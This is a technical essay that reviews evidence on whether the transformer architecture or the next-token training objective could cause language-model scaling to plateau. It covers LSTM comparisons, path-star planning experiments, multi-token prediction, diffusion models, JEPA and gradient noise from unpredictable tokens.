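Language models have been held back by their architecture at least once. In the mid-2010s, most of the best ones were LSTMs, an older type of network with a fixed-size memory. When Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers that had the same number of parameters, the two did equally well on the early tokens of a passage. After roughly 100 tokens, the LSTMs stopped improving, while the transformers kept improving as they had more of the passage to use.

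The LSTMs and transformers had the same objective, training text and earlier tokens to draw on, so they had the same entropy floor. The LSTM's extra loss therefore could not come from randomness in the text, or from the next-token objective, since the transformer trained on that objective too. That leaves the architecture, together with the methods used to train it. Someone who had only LSTMs might have concluded that text more than 100 tokens back does little to improve predictions.

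Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) had already tested how LSTMs use distant text. They shuffled, replaced or dropped words in the context and measured how much the perplexity rose. The LSTM used about 200 tokens of context on average, but word order mattered only within the last 50. Beyond that, it seemed to retain little more than the general topic.

An LSTM has to carry any information it will use later through every update of its memory. If a signal keeps 97% of its strength at each token, 5% is left after 100 tokens and practically nothing after 1,000. Correlations in text fade much more slowly. If the rate that Cagnetta and colleagues measured in TinyStories held over such distances, correlations at 1,000 tokens would still be about an eighth as strong as at 100. A transformer avoids this loss because it can draw directly on any token in its context window.

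### The gap at larger scales

Kaplan compared the architectures by number of parameters. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared LSTMs and transformers by training compute. They also trained a "retro" transformer, with four components restored to roughly their 2017 versions. They subtracted an assumed floor of 1.9 nats from every loss and fitted a power law to the remainders.

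| Network | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | about 2,400 times |
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 times |

(The last column follows from the exponents. All three are lower than Chinchilla's 0.154, which comes from a different tokenizer and different data.)

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the data alone sets the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gap at about 77 times for 2017 training budgets. For a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352,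 even with transformers that followed Kaplan's recipe for dividing compute between model size and data.

That last figure is extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters and was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The 2023 budget is about 60,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their estimate of all algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023, a factor of 3,360, depends on the difference between the exponents. When they made that difference 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860.

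The set-up also makes comparisons with large models difficult. The training sequences were only 128 tokens long, barely longer than the span over which Kaplan's LSTMs kept up with transformers, so the experiments probably missed much of the transformer's advantage on long passages. However, the LSTMs learned with a common shortcut that traces errors back through only 32 tokens, which may have made their memory worse than necessary.

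The LSTMs also had most of their parameters in the table that encodes the vocabulary. In the largest one, with a width of 384 and a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, the table held about 19 million of the 20.5 million parameters. In the largest transformer, it held less than half. The table's share would shrink in wider LSTMs, so their exponent might not stay at 0.067. Pearce and Song found that counting the vocabulary parameters differently was enough to distort Kaplan's recipe. Gundlach and colleagues did tune the learning rate separately for each kind of network, and a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version. But they found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and accept that better settings could narrow the gap.

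Other results don't all agree. In a test on long books, an LSTM redesigned for speed had a more favourable scaling law than a GPT-style transformer, although the transformer still predicted the text better at every budget tested. The case that transformers use distant text better is strong, but the exact difference in exponents is much less certain.

None of the networks in Gundlach's experiments plateaued. When the researchers estimated the loss floor from the data, within a range of 1.3 to 2.2 nats, it came out near 1.9 for all of them. With a worse architecture, the loss fell more slowly, but nobody could have told from the LSTM's curve alone that the architecture was at fault. Transformers could now be improving more slowly than a better architecture would, and their curve alone wouldn't show it.

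### A fixed number of steps per token

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. A model with 80 layers carries out 80 steps in sequence, however many the problem needs. Each layer does much of its work in parallel, but some problems are hard to split into parallel parts.

Suppose five numbered balls lie under five cups, and we want to work out where each ball ends up after a list of cup swaps. The obvious method is to go down the list and update the positions after every swap. A parallel machine could instead combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. It would need far fewer steps, 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for about a million, but the number of rounds would still grow with the length of the list.

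In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a simple kind of circuit, whose depth stays the same however long the input is, can reproduce whatever a transformer computes in one pass if the transformer stores numbers with limited precision. Most complexity theorists believe that such circuits can't solve the cup problem for lists of every length, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, any given transformer will fail once the list is long enough. More training data would not prevent the failure, though more layers would postpone it.

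Hahn, in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, reached a related result without relying on an unproved conjecture, though with stricter assumptions about the network. Attention takes a weighted average over earlier tokens, so in a long input any one token tends to have little influence. Yet changing a single digit in a string of zeros and ones always changes whether the number of ones is odd. Hahn proved that self-attention can't model periodic patterns like this, or hierarchical structure such as nested brackets, unless the number of layers or attention heads grows with the input. (Heads are the units within a layer that each compute their own average.)

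An LSTM can solve the odd-or-even problem with one bit of memory, but it models ordinary text worse than a transformer does, so an architecture that can compute more in theory doesn't necessarily reach a lower loss. Such problems are probably too rare in text to affect the loss much. If one token in 10,000 depended on a computation the model couldn't do, and this raised the loss on that token by 3 nats, the average loss would rise by 0.0003 nats, far less than the random variation between training runs.

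Kaplan and colleagues also found that depth has little effect on the average loss. A transformer with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. By their scaling law, closing a 3% gap takes a model about one and a half times larger, so the effect is noticeable but small for an eightfold difference in serial steps. They also trained transformers that reuse the same layers several times. These did slightly better for their number of parameters but used more compute per parameter. The limit on serial steps therefore seems to restrict performance on particular tasks, with only a small effect on the average loss.

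Even on those tasks, a model can get around the limit by writing out its working. In the cup problem, it could write down the new positions after every swap. Each line requires only one easy update to the previous line, which the model can read. Every token it writes adds another pass through all the layers, so the number of serial steps grows with the length of the working.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, it adds little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can solve the cup problem, along with every other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory. With a number of steps that grows as some power of the length, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps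 that grows that way. (The stronger results rest on technical assumptions about how the network normalises its numbers.)

A model can use this remedy when it writes an answer, but not in ordinary pretraining, where it must predict the next token of someone else's text in a single pass. If the author left out the working, the model cannot write it out before predicting. A small part of the loss could therefore remain even in a model that easily solves the same problem when it can write out the steps.

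### Long chains of steps

A network that can represent a procedure won't necessarily learn it. Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested this in *Faith and Fate* (2023), using multiplication of long numbers, logic puzzles and a problem of choosing numbers from a list under certain rules. Models of the time, including GPT-4, did much worse as the problems grew. Dziri's team also trained GPT-3 on many examples. It learned to solve problems of the sizes it had seen but did badly on bigger ones, even when the examples spelled out every step. The researchers concluded that the models were mostly matching pieces of computations from their training and had not learned the general method.

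They also pointed out that errors compound. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the answer, it will solve about 90% of problems with 10 steps, 37% with 100 steps and almost none with 1,000. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it would solve 37% even at 1,000 steps. A modest improvement in per-step accuracy can therefore let a model with the same architecture often solve long problems that it almost always failed before.

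The arithmetic applies to any system that works step by step without checking itself, so it doesn't show a limit specific to transformers. The experiments don't either, because a transformer that writes out its steps can in principle multiply numbers of any length that fits in its window. The failure was in the solution that training found. A better test would be to change only the architecture, and on at least one artificial planning problem, the path-star task, several architectures fail in the same way.

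Dziri's results are from the models of 2023. The AI publication Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* now describes language models as capable of many long, complicated tasks without human oversight, but still often unreliable at them. That is roughly what one would expect if errors per step had become rarer without disappearing, rather than if there were a fixed barrier. Composition failures are also weak evidence about the average loss, since most tokens in ordinary text don't depend on a long calculation that the author has left out.

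### The output layer

The last layer of a language model could, in principle, affect every prediction. It receives everything the network has computed about the context as a list of numbers, typically several thousand long. The layer then scores each of the tens or hundreds of thousands of entries in the vocabulary by multiplying the numbers in this list by the matching numbers in the entry's own fixed list and adding up the products. Finally, it turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function.

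As an extreme case, suppose the network describes the context with a single number, h, and the fixed values for "tea", "coffee" and "milk" are −1, 0 and 1. Each word's score is h times its value, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. A positive h makes "milk" the most likely word, and a negative h makes it "tea". If h is zero, each word has a probability of one third. No value of h makes "coffee" more likely than both other words, so even in a context where the next word is certain to be "coffee", the loss is at least ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Other fixed values would only change which word has the middle value. With two numbers per context, the fixed values for the three words could be the corners of a triangle, and the network could make any of the words almost certain.

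Real models have enough numbers to make almost any single word likely, but not to produce every combination of probabilities across all contexts. Zhilin Yang and colleagues called this the softmax bottleneck in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2018). The table of scores for every context and every word has a rank no higher than the network's width. If the true table for natural language has a higher rank, the model can't match it exactly. Yang and colleagues removed this restriction by averaging several sets of probabilities, and obtained a lower perplexity on standard tests.

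Unlike the limit on serial steps, this one can raise the average loss and even cause a plateau. Nathan Godey and colleagues argued in *Why Do Small Language Models Underperform?* (2024) that it explains why some small models get worse late in training and then level off. In their account, the network is too narrow to represent the probabilities it is trained to predict, so training on more text stops helping.

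But the bottleneck loosens as a network gets wider, and developers normally widen their models as they scale them up. The loss it causes is therefore part of the loss that shrinks with more parameters. The bottleneck would be a permanent limit only if developers kept the width fixed, or if the loss it causes shrank so slowly that it eventually exceeded all other sources of loss.

### The context window

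A short context window raises the entropy floor, and therefore the average loss, for every architecture. If we extrapolate the rate that Cagnetta and colleagues measured on WikiText, making the context ten times longer would remove a little under half of the uncertainty that more context could resolve. This estimate may be optimistic, since the rate might not hold over long distances.

The architecture could limit scaling through the computation that long context windows require. Kaplan and colleagues give a formula for the operations that a standard transformer needs per token. The ratio of the part that depends on the window to the part that doesn't is the window's length divided by 12 times the network's width. For a network with a width of 8,192, their window of 1,024 tokens adds about 1% to the computation per token. A window of 100,000 tokens roughly doubles it, and a window of a million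 multiplies it by about 11. Many developers now use forms of attention that need less computation, so the actual increase can be smaller. But if attention did make long windows impractical, the loss would level off above what a more efficient architecture could reach.

A model may also accept a long input without using it well. Chroma, a company that sells a database for AI applications, tested 18 language models and found that they performed unevenly as inputs grew longer. It notes that a popular test, where the model must find one sentence in a long document, mostly measures whether the model can spot matching words. Models can therefore do well on it and still struggle with questions phrased differently from the text. Chroma has a commercial interest in this result because its customers use its product to select what goes into the context. It also measured performance on tasks, not next-token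 loss, and the results don't establish whether the trouble comes from attention itself or from a shortage of long documents in training.

### Do newer architectures change the exponent?

The main rivals to the pure transformer bring back an improved version of the LSTM's fixed-size memory. State-space models such as Mamba update this memory in a way that allows a whole passage to be processed in parallel during training, which an ordinary LSTM can't do. Hybrids combine these layers with a smaller number of attention layers, so the model can still look up distant tokens directly.

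These designs mainly save compute on long inputs. In a 2025 study of scaling laws, Maximilian Beck and colleagues compared transformers with a redesigned LSTM that stores information in a matrix. They reported that the LSTM scaled better in typical conditions and that its advantage grew with context length. Attention needs more compute per token as the context grows, while a fixed-size memory does not. This difference would produce such an advantage even if both networks learned equally well from each token.

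Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi Linear* (2025) compared a hybrid with a full-attention model. At the same compute, the hybrid reached a slightly lower loss, and the two scaling curves were almost parallel. This suggests that the hybrid improves the scaling law's constant but leaves its exponent almost unchanged.

The changes that Gundlach and colleagues made within the transformer had a similar effect. Going from the retro version to the modern one raised the exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093. They also cite earlier work that found little change in exponents across architectures, although one study of speech found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs. The move away from the LSTM is the best candidate so far for an architectural change that altered the exponent for text, though the exact size of its effect is in doubt.

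The newer designs do not necessarily escape the limit on serial steps either. Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal showed in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that Mamba and similar models are subject to the same restriction as transformers. These models carry a memory through the text, but they cannot solve the cup problem because they update that memory in a way simple enough to compute in parallel. Versions with more complicated updates can solve it.

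A better constant is useful, but it would do little about a plateau. Halving the compute an architecture needs at every scale lowers the loss as much as doubling the compute budget. With an exponent of 0.093, that is a one-time reduction of about 6% in the loss above the floor. To end a plateau caused by the transformer, a new architecture's loss would have to fall faster with scale or level off at a lower value.

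Such an architecture could easily look bad in a small test. Suppose its exponent is 0.12 instead of 0.093, but its loss above the floor is 20% higher than a transformer's at 10¹⁷ operations. It would catch up only at about 860 times that compute. At 10²³ operations, its loss above the floor would be 17% lower than the transformer's, but most researchers would have dropped it long before then. Gundlach and colleagues note more generally that improvements which depend on scale are hard to identify early. The lack of an obviously better architecture in small experiments is therefore weak evidence that transformers are close to the best possible.

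Several well-known researchers think that language models need replacing. The publication Transformer reports that some of them doubt whether the structure of these models can represent the world as people do, while others blame the way the models learn. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is working on a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. It also changes the objective, because it predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of the individual words or pixels. If it succeeded where transformers had stalled, we still wouldn't know whether the architecture or the objective had been the obstacle.

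## Could the next-token objective be the limit?

In the ideal case, the next-token objective would not limit the model. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones, so a network that can represent those probabilities would reach the entropy floor if it were trained perfectly on unlimited text.

A model that gets every next-token probability right would also give whole passages the right probabilities. Suppose 30% of recipes begin with "boil", and "rice" comes next in half of those. Then "boil rice" opens 15% of recipes, and a model with both probabilities right writes that opening 15% of the time. In the same way, multiplying next-token probabilities can reproduce any distribution over texts, including texts that took planning to write. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) call this argument the chain-rule defence in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*.

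The next-token objective could therefore be the limit in only two ways. Finite training may not come close to the ideal, which could flatten the loss. Or matching human text may be the wrong goal, in which case the model would disappoint even if the loss fell to its floor.

The blog post *Is Pre-training Hitting a Wall?* treats these complaints as one. It argues, without data, that once a model has learned the real patterns in its text, further next-token training mostly fits spurious correlations. This would disturb the scaling law only if the correlations failed in new text, because learning them would then raise the loss there, which is ordinary overfitting. Learning a correlation that holds in new text lowers the loss, even if the correlation isn't causal.

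### A task that next-token training failed to learn

Bachmann and Nagarajan looked for a simple task on which next-token training fails. Their path-star graph has a central node with several arms. In a small example, the arms are 4→8→2→7 and 4→5→3→9. The model receives the links in random order, such as 3→9, 4→8, 2→7, 4→5, 8→2, 5→3, followed by the start (4) and the goal (7). It has to write the path 4, 8, 2, 7.

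Only the first step is difficult, because 4 leads to both 8 and 5. Working backwards from 7 makes it easy, because only 2 leads to 7 and only 8 leads to 2, so the first step is to 8.

During training, however, the model sees the correct earlier tokens whenever it predicts the next one, which is called teacher forcing. To predict 2, it sees 8 and only has to find the link that starts with 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

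Once a model has learned the shortcut, its loss on the later nodes is almost zero, so they no longer help it learn to find routes. It can learn that only from the first step, where a nearly correct method scores no better than a guess. If each of four backward lookups had 10 candidate operations, training would have to find one combination in 10,000, and the loss would not fall as it got closer.

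Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 and a Mamba model on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about as often as picking an arm at random would, which is half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if it led to the wrong goal.

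This plateau is above the entropy floor, which is zero for the answer because each graph has only one correct answer. A model that can't tell two arms apart has a loss of at least 0.693 nats on the first step, or 0.231 nats per token averaged over the three nodes after the start. Switching from a transformer to Mamba doesn't help.

Two changes to the training helped. Models trained to write the path from the goal back to the start learned it easily, so both architectures can represent a solution. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried "teacherless" training, which replaces the earlier answer tokens with identical dummy tokens, so the model must predict every node from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, where the model learned the nodes nearest the goal first. In most cases, though, the models couldn't even fit the training data.

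The correct solution would have had the lowest next-token loss. The objective's only flaw was that training on it didn't lead to that solution.

### How far does the failure extend?

Later work has made the failure look narrower. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced it, then had the model predict only the first step. This removed the shortcut, but the model still failed. The shortcut therefore does harm because it keeps the model from learning to find routes from the tokens that could have taught it. Without the training signal from those tokens, the first step is very hard to learn.

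In a second paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) got small transformers to learn the task with ordinary next-token training after modest changes to the data. The changes that worked included hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer tokens, mixing graphs with arms of different lengths, and naming a random node on the arm as the goal, so that some problems needed only a short search. Frydenlund concludes that path-star is an unusually fragile task and that the problem should matter much less in complex tasks. But all of these methods stopped working as the graphs grew.

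Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) made an even smaller change in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*. They computed the loss on the description of the graph as well as on the answer, as ordinary pretraining would. Standard transformers then reached perfect accuracy, whereas training on the answer alone was slow or stalled. Predicting the description seems to have helped the models learn the graph's structure, even though the description is largely random.

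The transformer's accuracy jumped once when it had apparently learned to follow single links, and again much later when it could find whole routes. Accuracy was flat for a long stretch between the jumps, so someone who stopped training then would have seen a plateau that more data would soon have ended. However, the number of examples needed rose steeply with the size of the graph, and the researchers stopped at 50 million examples.

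Nagarajan also helped find an exception to his own result. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) taught models the links of a single giant graph in separate examples, so the models had to store the graph in their parameters instead of reading it from the prompt. With next-token training, both a transformer and Mamba then found routes that they had never seen as a whole. The transformer had arranged the nodes internally so that their positions reflected their distance in the graph, which made finding a route more like reading a map than doing a long search. Language models also learn most of their facts from scattered documents, so this version may be closer to pretraining. On the large graphs, however, the model had to see each link in both directions.

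A milder claim is that next-token training works but wastes data. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, using artificial tasks that loosely resemble creative work. In one task, the model learns from examples that each list two children and then their parent, and it must produce new combinations. The natural method is to pick a parent first and then two of its children. But because the parent comes last in the text, the model can infer it from the children, so under next-token training it tends to learn pair by pair which children go together. With 100 parents who have 50 children each, there are 5,000 parent-child links to learn but about 250,000 pairs.

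Nagarajan and colleagues measured the share of outputs that were valid, distinct and absent from the training data. On artificial tasks, adding teacherless training to the fine-tuning of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model raised that share almost fivefold. The effect nearly disappeared when models summarised real news articles. The larger models' summaries became only slightly more varied, and the smaller models' summaries were no more varied. The researchers expect the gap on the artificial tasks to narrow as the training set grows. If so, the objective would slow scaling rather than cause a plateau.

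### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction is a simpler way to train a model to predict further ahead. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which one network feeds several output layers. One layer predicts the next token, another predicts the token after that, and so on. Training minimises their average loss. Afterwards, the model can run without the extra output layers and generate one token at a time as usual.

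In the path-star example, the second output has to predict 2 before the model has seen 8, so looking up a single link is no longer enough. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* that models trained to predict one extra token solved graphs with two arms of five nodes after half a million examples. Models trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy for every amount of data and every model size tested. In a simplified two-layer transformer, the researchers traced the difference to the extra output, which gives the first layer a separate signal to attend to the goal. The second layer can then find the link leading to the goal.

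Removing the shortcut explains only part of the benefit of multi-token prediction. In a second task, Huang and colleagues used trees that branch at every step, so the previous node never determines the next one. Next-token training now improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings.

| Task | Next-token training | Predicting seven tokens |
|---|---|---|
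| Countdown: combine given numbers to reach a target | 60% | 65% |
| 3-SAT: find true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions | 10% | 87% |

Gains on language models are smaller than the best of these. Gloeckle and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems than a comparable next-token model on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. The method became more useful as models grew.

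Developers have adopted multi-token prediction in some leading models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses a version that predicts the extra tokens in sequence instead of in parallel. Adoption is weak evidence that next-token training was holding models back, because multi-token prediction also makes models faster to run. Gloeckle and colleagues' models that predicted four tokens at once generated text up to three times as fast.

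A model can also plan better while having a higher next-token loss. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that three methods that add extra token predictions all made next-token prediction clearly worse. One possible reason is that the extra predictions compete for the same network. They also have a higher entropy floor, because they are made without access to the tokens in between. A laboratory that judged a new objective only by next-token loss might therefore reject one that improved the model's abilities.

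Experimental results differ on which replacement works. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) describes a model that reads forwards from the start of a text and backwards from its end. This model solved the path-star task, while a forward-only transformer that predicted every future token did not. Huang and colleagues succeeded with a forward-only model, but in a different setting. Frydenlund found that small changes in the setting can decide the outcome, and advises against using the task to rank methods.

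### Diffusion models and repeated text

Diffusion language models change the objective more thoroughly. Training hides a random selection of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the remaining tokens on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with all tokens hidden and fills them in over several rounds.

This matters when a developer trains on the same text more than once. A ten-token sentence gives a next-token model the same ten predictions on every pass. A diffusion model predicts hidden tokens, and there are 1,023 ways to hide at least one of the ten, so it can get a different set of tokens to predict on each pass.

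*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared diffusion with next-token training over many epochs, or passes through the same data. With 100 million unique tokens, the loss fell by 67% for diffusion models and by 48% for next-token models. These percentages exaggerate the difference in final loss if diffusion starts from a higher loss. For example, a 67% fall from 10 nats would end at 3.3, and a 48% fall from 7 nats would end at 3.6. Still, with enough epochs, the diffusion models reached a lower loss at every data size tested.

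*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) tested when diffusion models start to outperform next-token models. Each model had a billion parameters and trained on 96 billion tokens, including repeats, but the number of unique tokens varied.

| Unique tokens | Epochs | Result on benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 192 | Diffusion overtook next-token training |
| 1.5 billion | 64 | About the most data at which the crossover still occurred during training |
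| 96 billion | 1 | Next-token training finished ahead |

Next-token training was therefore the better objective when new text was plentiful. If diffusion has an advantage in pretraining, it depends on text being so scarce that it has to be repeated dozens of times.

The comparison has other weaknesses as a test of the objective:

- A diffusion model can use the tokens on both sides of a gap, while a next-token model sees only what came before. The comparison therefore changes how information flows through the network as well as what training optimises.
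- Diffusion needs considerably more epochs and compute before its advantage appears.
- The losses aren't quite the same quantity. Diffusion models usually give only an upper bound on their loss, so their true loss may be lower than the reported one.
- Next-token models overfit repeated text, and better protection against overfitting might close part of the gap. In Frydenlund's experiments, randomly hiding some of the earlier answer tokens was enough to make a next-token model learn path-star on small graphs.

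Results on the path-star task also suggest why diffusion can learn from less data. Trainin and colleagues found that their diffusion model needed far fewer examples than a next-token model and filled in the path backwards from the goal. The two models needed about the same number of examples when both had to write the path in reverse, and also when both had to predict only the difficult first step. The diffusion model had the advantage of choosing its own order, and Trainin and colleagues point out that it had not really learned to look ahead.

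### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun's best-known objection is that small error rates add up over a long answer. Any token may be wrong, and the model then has to continue from its own mistake. Dziri's team saw errors add up this way in long calculations. If each token had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, only about 13% of 200-token answers would be free of mistakes.

Compounding mistakes can't explain a plateau in the loss. When the loss is measured on human text, the model predicts each token from the actual earlier tokens, so its mistakes don't carry over from one prediction to the next. They carry over only when the model generates its own text.

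Even there, the argument assumes that a mistake is permanent. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that a model could check its work and go back. Suppose that a model with a 1% error rate notices and repairs 95% of its errors before they matter. The effective rate is then 0.05%, and a 200-token answer comes out right 90% of the time instead of 13%. Nothing in next-token prediction prevents this, because the words "that was wrong" are ordinary tokens too. (Reinforcement learning can reward a model for such corrections.)

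Current models could hardly complete the long tasks they do if 1% of their tokens contained an error that they could not repair.

Bachmann and Nagarajan consider path-star a more serious problem because the model never learned to plan, so a checking program would have no plan to recover. This seems too pessimistic for path-star itself. A model that has learned to follow any arm could try one, see that it ends in the wrong place, and try another. Trying routes one by one becomes impractical when there are many choices. With two options at each of 20 steps, there are about a million routes.

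### Predicting representations instead of words

LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), uses three networks. One turns the visible part of the input into a list of numbers, another does the same for the hidden part, and a third estimates the second list from the first. The score depends on how close the estimate is, so the lists can leave out details not worth predicting, such as the position of every leaf on a tree or the choice between "big" and "large".

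This freedom lets the networks predict perfectly without learning anything, by turning every input into the same list of numbers. Developers have to add safeguards against this. Next-token loss doesn't have the problem, because the model cannot change the tokens it has to predict.

The best evidence for JEPA comes from outside language. According to Transformer, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move particular objects on command without having seen them before. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, wants to combine such a model with a system that acts and learns from the consequences.

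Hai Huang, LeCun and Randall Balestriero applied the idea to text in *LLM-JEPA* (2025). They kept an ordinary language model and its next-token loss, and added a second loss term that trains the model to predict the representation of one version of some content, such as code, from the representation of another, such as an English description of that code. They reported improvements on several models. The method needs paired data, which most web text doesn't provide, and it supplements the next-token objective more than it replaces it.

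Other experiments also train a model's internal representations to anticipate what comes next. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers* describes a transformer that learns to predict its own next internal state along with the next token. It solved every path-star graph tested, unlike the multi-token methods. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) let a model run several internal steps ahead at selected points before choosing a token, and trained those steps to match the tokens that followed. This did much better than ordinary next-token training on mazes and Sudoku, but it also used more computation at those points, which could account for part of the gain.

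These tests used puzzles and fairly small models. They show that next-token training can be improved for tasks that need foresight, but nobody has shown that models trained with a representation-based objective keep improving at a scale where models trained on next-token prediction have stopped improving.

### Is imitation capped at human level?

Critics of next-token prediction argue that a model trained to match human text should end up, at best, as good as the people who wrote it. For example, a perfect imitator of weak chess players would blunder as often as they do.

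Yet a model can outperform the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on chess game records and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They proved that low-temperature sampling, which makes a model favour its most likely choices, can produce this effect.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest split evenly among three different mistakes, 20% each. A model that imitates them exactly plays the best move 40% of the time. Sampling from it at a temperature of 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results to add up to 1. The best move was twice as likely as each mistake and is now 1,024 times as likely, so the model plays it 99.7% of the time. Low-temperature sampling is in effect a vote among the players, in which their individual errors cancel out.

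The vote fails when many people make the same mistake. If 60% of players make the same bad move, a low temperature makes the model play it almost every time. Zhang and colleagues' result therefore doesn't mean that a model can improve on every body of human text.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this cancelling of errors "skill denoising" and describes two other ways a model can exceed its sources. In skill selection, the model relies on whichever source is strong on the task at hand. In skill generalisation, it combines what different sources know to do something none of them could. Using simulated experts with different areas of knowledge, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues found that several kinds of diversity in the data helped models exceed their sources. A large collection of human writing has much of that diversity, so a model trained on it is probably not limited to the level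 of its best single author.

Predicting text can also take more skill than writing it. Someone who multiplies two large primes can write the product first and the primes after it. The writer only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factorise it. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). A model with human ability could still reduce its loss on such text, so training would continue to reward improvement.

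Bachmann and Nagarajan cite a 2022 experiment in which language models predicted the next token of web text, the task they are trained on, better than humans did. They caution that this may reflect the models' wider knowledge and does not show that the models can plan. Even so, the experiment shows that next-token training can take models past human skill at prediction.

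## Do unpredictable tokens drown out the learning signal?

Next-token training gives every token the same weight. Some tokens, such as a stranger's surname or an arbitrary choice between two synonyms, remain unpredictable however good the model becomes. They raise the entropy floor and also add noise to training, because the model keeps adjusting its parameters in response to them. If these useless adjustments outweighed the useful ones, the loss could level off while the text still contained patterns to learn.

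### The gradient from one token

Training computes the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each number in the network, and then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The calculation starts from the output scores. If the model gives vocabulary entry k the score z_k, its softmax probability is q_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j). When the next token turns out to be y, the loss is

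−log q_y = −z_y + log Σ e^(z_j)

The derivative with respect to z_k is q_k − 1 if k is the token that came next, and q_k otherwise. The gradient on the scores is therefore the predicted distribution minus a vector with a one for the observed token and zeros elsewhere.

Here is the gradient on the score for "tea" in three contexts where the next word is "tea" or "coffee":

| Context | If "tea" comes next | If "coffee" comes next | Average |
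|---|---|---|---|
| Always "tea", and the model is certain of it | 0 | (never happens) | 0 |
| Half and half, and the model gives each 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Half and half, but the model gives "tea" 0.8 | −0.2 | +0.8 | +0.3 |

In the second row, the model is already perfect and the average gradient is zero, but each occurrence still pushes the score up or down by the same amount. More training does not make these pushes smaller.

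In general, the average gradient is q − p, the model's error. The variation around that average depends only on the true probabilities p. Summed over the vocabulary, its variance is 1 − Σp², which is 0 for a certain token, 0.5 for a coin flip and 0.99 for a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. As the model improves, the signal shrinks towards zero, but the noise from unpredictable tokens stays the same. (How much of that noise reaches each parameter also depends on the network between the parameters and the scores.)

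### A rare signal among noisy tokens

Suppose that one token in 1,000 could still teach the model some skill, and that changing the parameters in one direction would improve that skill. Along that direction, the gradient averages 0.1 for the informative tokens and zero for all others. In both groups, individual tokens' gradients vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.5.

- Averaged over all tokens, the signal is 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.0001.
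- The noise in an average over n tokens is 0.5 / √n.
- The two are equal, a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, when √n = 5,000, so n is 25 million tokens.

Now suppose the developer could mask the uninformative tokens, keeping them as context but ignoring their loss. The signal is then 0.1, and 25 informative tokens are enough to match the noise. It takes about 25,000 tokens of text to find that many, so masking reduces the text needed by a factor of 1,000.

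This is the worst case, because all the noise overlaps with the signal. A network with billions of parameters can change in a huge number of directions, so the gradient from a stranger's surname may have little to do with the gradient for arithmetic. If the gradients from uninformative tokens had a standard deviation of only 0.05 along the useful direction, about 275,000 tokens would be enough without masking.

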